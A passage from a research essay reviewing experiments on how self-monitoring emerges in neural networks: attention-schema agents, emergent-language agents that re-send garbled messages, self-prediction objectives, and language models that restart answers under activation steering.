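So a model of attention can be very useful, but the experimenters had supplied this one. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) gave their agent a spare grid containing a black square, which it could move independently of the spotlight. When noise turned half the pixels black, the agent learned to move the square in a way that hinted at the spotlight's position. A separate network could locate the spotlight 60% of the time from the noisy picture alone and 81% when it also received the square. When the researchers made the square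 move at random, the agent's tracking score fell from 3.74 out of 4 to 0.93.

They also trained one agent at each of five noise levels. The square helped most at intermediate levels. At the highest level, every pixel outside the spotlight was black, which made the spotlight obvious, and moving the square at random did little harm. Even then, the square's learned movements carried more information about the spotlight than random ones did, so the agent had developed a model of its attention even though it hardly needed one.

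One likely reason is that moving the square carried no penalty. The same network controlled both the square and the spotlight, so their movements could become correlated even if this served no purpose, and training put no pressure on the network to separate them. We should expect useless self-monitoring to be absent only where it is penalized.

### Agents that notice a garbled message

Wu and Xiao (2026) included such a cost in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*. They trained ten pairs of agents by reinforcement learning, from random weights and without any human text, so the agents could not have learned self-monitoring by imitating people. Despite the title, Wu and Xiao do not claim that the agents are conscious.

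Each agent has a private state (0, 1 or 2) and a context (0 to 5). At each of ten steps, it chooses one action that depends on its own state and another that depends on its partner's. The second action is right if it equals

(partner's state + own context + *t*) mod 3

where *t* is the number of the step and "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3. If the partner's state is 1, the agent's context is 4 and *t* is 2, the right action is 1.

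An agent receives its own state only at the first step and never receives its partner's. It must therefore remember its own state and learn its partner's from messages. A message is either silence or one of six tokens with no fixed meaning, and speaking slightly reduces the agent's reward. Communication raised the agents' accuracy on the partner's state from 33% (chance) to 91%. Each pair developed its own code, and messages from an agent in another pair were on average useless.

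During training, random tokens replaced a quarter of the messages. At the next step, each agent received an echo of its message as transmitted. The agents learned to speak again when the echo differed from the token they had chosen. A garbled message made the sender 11.8 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step, on average, and the effect was positive in all ten pairs. Garbling had almost no effect on whether the partner spoke.

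Wu and Xiao describe this as a comparison between the echo and what the agent intended to send. They could always read the chosen token from the agent's memory with a simple probe, but this is weak evidence because the agent selects its message by applying a linear readout to that same memory, so the token has to be there. An intervention gives better evidence. When they forced an agent to send a token it had not chosen, it responded just as it did when they falsified the echo of a correctly sent message. The echo of the forced token matched what was sent, so the agent must have compared the echo with its own choice.

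They then trained new agents with different information in the extra input. The table gives the results, in percentage points, from a test that forces a mismatch, which is why the first figure is larger than 11.8.

| Extra input during training | Rise in speaking after a change to own message | Rise in speaking after a change to partner's message | Value of the next message to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
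| Echo of own message | 23.1 | −0.1 | 11.1 |
| Nothing | 0.0 | −0.3 | 5.8 |
| Own message from another episode | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| Both agents' messages, unlabelled | 23.5 | 7.0 | 11.2 |

Agents that received their own messages from another episode learned to ignore them, although the messages had the same statistics as a real echo, so an extra input is not enough to produce the response. Agents also do not need a label to identify their own message. When both messages arrived in random order, agents still responded much more strongly to a change in their own. Agents communicated about equally well in all four conditions.

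The last column measures whether the sender's next message helps to repair the damage. Wu and Xiao replaced that message with an unrelated one from the same sender and calculated

(R_mismatch, real − R_mismatch, replaced) − (R_clean, real − R_clean, replaced)

where R is the partner's later accuracy about the sender's state. Agents without useful feedback still scored about 6 points, probably because any later message is worth more after a garbled one. The learned response therefore accounts for only about half of the 11 points.

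Its effect on the whole task was smaller still. Communication improved accuracy about the partner's state by 54.2 points with the echo and 52.4 without it. Under ordinary noise, only three pairs often spoke again after a garbled message. Five did so a little less than 10% of the time, and two hardly ever did. The new token matched the echoed one in 39% of cases, so not every response was a correction. Even so, a small advantage was apparently enough for training to produce the response.

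The response was strongest when it was most useful. A mismatch at step 1 made the sender 36.0 points more likely to speak, and the sender's next message was worth 25.0 points to the partner. At step 3, when the partner usually already knew the sender's state, the figures were 2.6 and 1.1, and the 1.1 was not clearly different from zero. The agents receive the step number, so they may have learned when to respond without estimating how useful a correction would be.

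In another version, a sender's state sometimes changed after it had sent messages about the old one. If a mismatch followed, the sender almost always chose the token for its new state instead of repeating its old message or the garbled one. This result comes from only four pairs, but it is evidence against the idea that senders have a fixed habit of repeating whatever went wrong.

These experiments meet the first two requirements for selection and come close to the third. Feedback from another episode leaves the task and its reward unchanged, but also removes the information agents need to detect a mismatch. A cleaner control, which none of the four conditions provides, would keep the accurate echo but never garble messages during training. Agents could then compare the echo with the message they meant to send, but would gain nothing from doing so.

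### From small agents to language models

Wu and Xiao's result shows that reward alone can produce self-monitoring, with no human text to imitate and no built-in module for comparing outputs. This makes selection a more plausible explanation for any self-monitoring in language models, although it can't show that selection happened in them.

The two cases are similar. Each token a language model writes returns to it as input, much like an echo, and a prefilled word resembles a garbled message. Even without prefills, sampling sometimes picks a token to which the model gave a low probability. If, for illustration, this derailed the reasoning at 1% of tokens, a reply of 1,000 tokens would contain about ten such slips, and a model that noticed them could earn more reward. Reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining, could therefore create pressure toward self-monitoring without anyone intending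 it.

Wu and Xiao's agents are very different from language models, though. They have one task, seven possible messages and a memory of 128 numbers, and the experimenters garbled their messages often enough to make noticing worthwhile. The agents also detect a change in what they sent, not a change in their internal state. This is closer to disowning a prefilled word than to detecting an injected thought, and Lindsey's experiments suggest that those two abilities depend on different mechanisms.

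Researchers could test for the same pressure in a language model by training two copies with reinforcement learning and replacing some of the tokens each one writes. The replacements would be equally unlikely in both copies, but they would appear in the first copy's reasoning, where a mistake can spoil the answer, and after the second copy's answer, where noticing them has no benefit. If only the first copy became better at recognising prefills, that would be good evidence of selection. If it also became better at detecting injected concepts, that improvement would be a by-product.

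### Rewarding self-prediction directly

Researchers have also added self-modelling to the training objective itself. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews while also predicting some of their own activations. The loss was

L = w_c · L_c + (w_s / n) · Σ_i (â_i − a_i)²

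where L_c is the ordinary classification loss, a_i is one of *n* activations, â_i is the network's prediction of it, and the two weights w_c and w_s set the importance of each task.

This extra task made the networks simpler. The weights in the final layer became less spread out, and the estimated number of parameters the network effectively used fell. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, although it rose a little on film reviews. Giving self-prediction too much weight prevented the smallest digit networks from learning the main task.

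Premakumar and colleagues explain the simplification by noting that training can change the activations as well as the predictions. If a network has no information about an activation and always predicts its average, the expected squared error equals the activation's variance. Training that reduces the variance from 4 to 1 therefore removes three quarters of the error, even though the network has learned nothing more about itself.

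A network may also need very little self-knowledge to predict its own activations. In the networks for digits and film reviews, the layer that makes the predictions receives the activations it has to predict, so it could just copy them. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) proposes a harder target, in which a network learns to predict how a change to its own structure would affect what it does, and copying a current activation would not be enough.

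If self-prediction seldom improves the main task, ordinary training is unlikely to produce it. But it might help networks work together. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) trained some image classifiers to predict their own attention, which didn't improve their classification. They then trained networks to tell another network's real attention patterns from scrambled ones. Accuracy was 81% when both networks had been trained to predict their own attention and 53% when neither had. Guessing would give 50%.

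Most of the gain came from giving a schema to the network under observation. Accuracy was 71% when only that network had one and 55% when only the observer did. Farrell and colleagues conclude that modelling its own attention makes a network easier for others to read. However, their schema module also switched some attention scores off, which added zeros to the recorded patterns. Those zeros may make the patterns easier to tell from scrambled ones, whether or not the network models itself.

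Networks with a schema also did better when two of them had to colour a picture without overlapping. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, compared with 1.76 for pairs without. This agrees with preliminary results in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023). But a model learning to predict existing text has no partner that has to anticipate it, so this benefit can't explain self-monitoring that arises in pretraining.

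### Language models that recover in mid-answer

Large language models can also return to the subject after a disturbance pushes them off it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and mathematical subjects while adding an unrelated concept to the residual stream at every token of the answer. Steering like this is the same kind of intervention as concept injection, but the researchers did not tell the models to look for it. They adjusted the strength for each concept so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100.

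In one example, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards the topic of body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. Its score rose from 0 to 75. The steering was still active, and the new explanation included a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama 3.3 70B openly restarted 7.4% of its steered answers. About half of these restarts led to a better attempt, or 3.8% of all steered answers. For the four smaller models, that figure was below 1%. Because the models differ in training and architecture as well as size, the comparison doesn't show what made the difference.

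In 7,892 trials without steering, no model restarted an answer. This shows that steering caused the restarts, but not that the models detected the steering. The answers without steering averaged about 91 out of 100, so they contained little to correct.

A further control suggests that the model mostly notices the problem by reading what it has written, which is not introspection as defined here. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. On the same prompts with steering, it restarted only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of the restarts helped. The model can therefore notice that an answer has gone wrong when its internal state is not being steered, and steering seems to interfere.

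After the restart, the model often stays on the subject even though the steering continues, which is harder to explain. The on-topic words it has just written could keep it there. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave the steered model an on-topic passage as long as the corrected part of its answer and scored what it wrote next. The continuation scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 without such a passage and 54.5 for the model's own corrected text. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement.

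The other half could come from an internal mechanism that resists steering, but there are simpler possibilities. An explicit correction may keep a model on the subject better than an ordinary passage does. The comparison may also be uneven, because the paper counts a recovery only if the later attempt is better than the first, whereas nobody selected the other continuations for success.

McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 sparse-autoencoder features that seem to contribute to restarts. Removing them reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, a drop of 25%, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity caused no such drop. On 20 new prompts, removing the 26 features reduced successful recoveries by 30% to 45%.

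These 26 features may respond to whether an answer fits its question rather than to steering. The researchers found them by comparing answers paired with the right question and the same answers paired with the wrong one, all written without steering, and such a search would find features that track fit. About half of the features were more active when the answer did fit, and removing either half reduced recoveries by a similar amount, so together they do more than detect irrelevant text.

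Making a model restart is much easier than making its restarts successful. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the restart rate to 31.7%, but still only about half of the restarts helped. McKenzie and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on invented examples of an assistant correcting itself. Increasing the share of these examples in the training data made the model restart more often, but didn't change the share of restarts that improved the answer.

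This result would be expected if imitation teaches the outward sign of self-monitoring without improving the monitoring. But this was one experiment on a small model, and steering continued after each restart, which may have limited how well the model could correct itself. The training examples also involved no steering, so the model did not practice recovering while a disturbance continued. Reinforcement learning under steering, with a reward for the final answer, would provide that practice and make resisting the disturbance directly useful.
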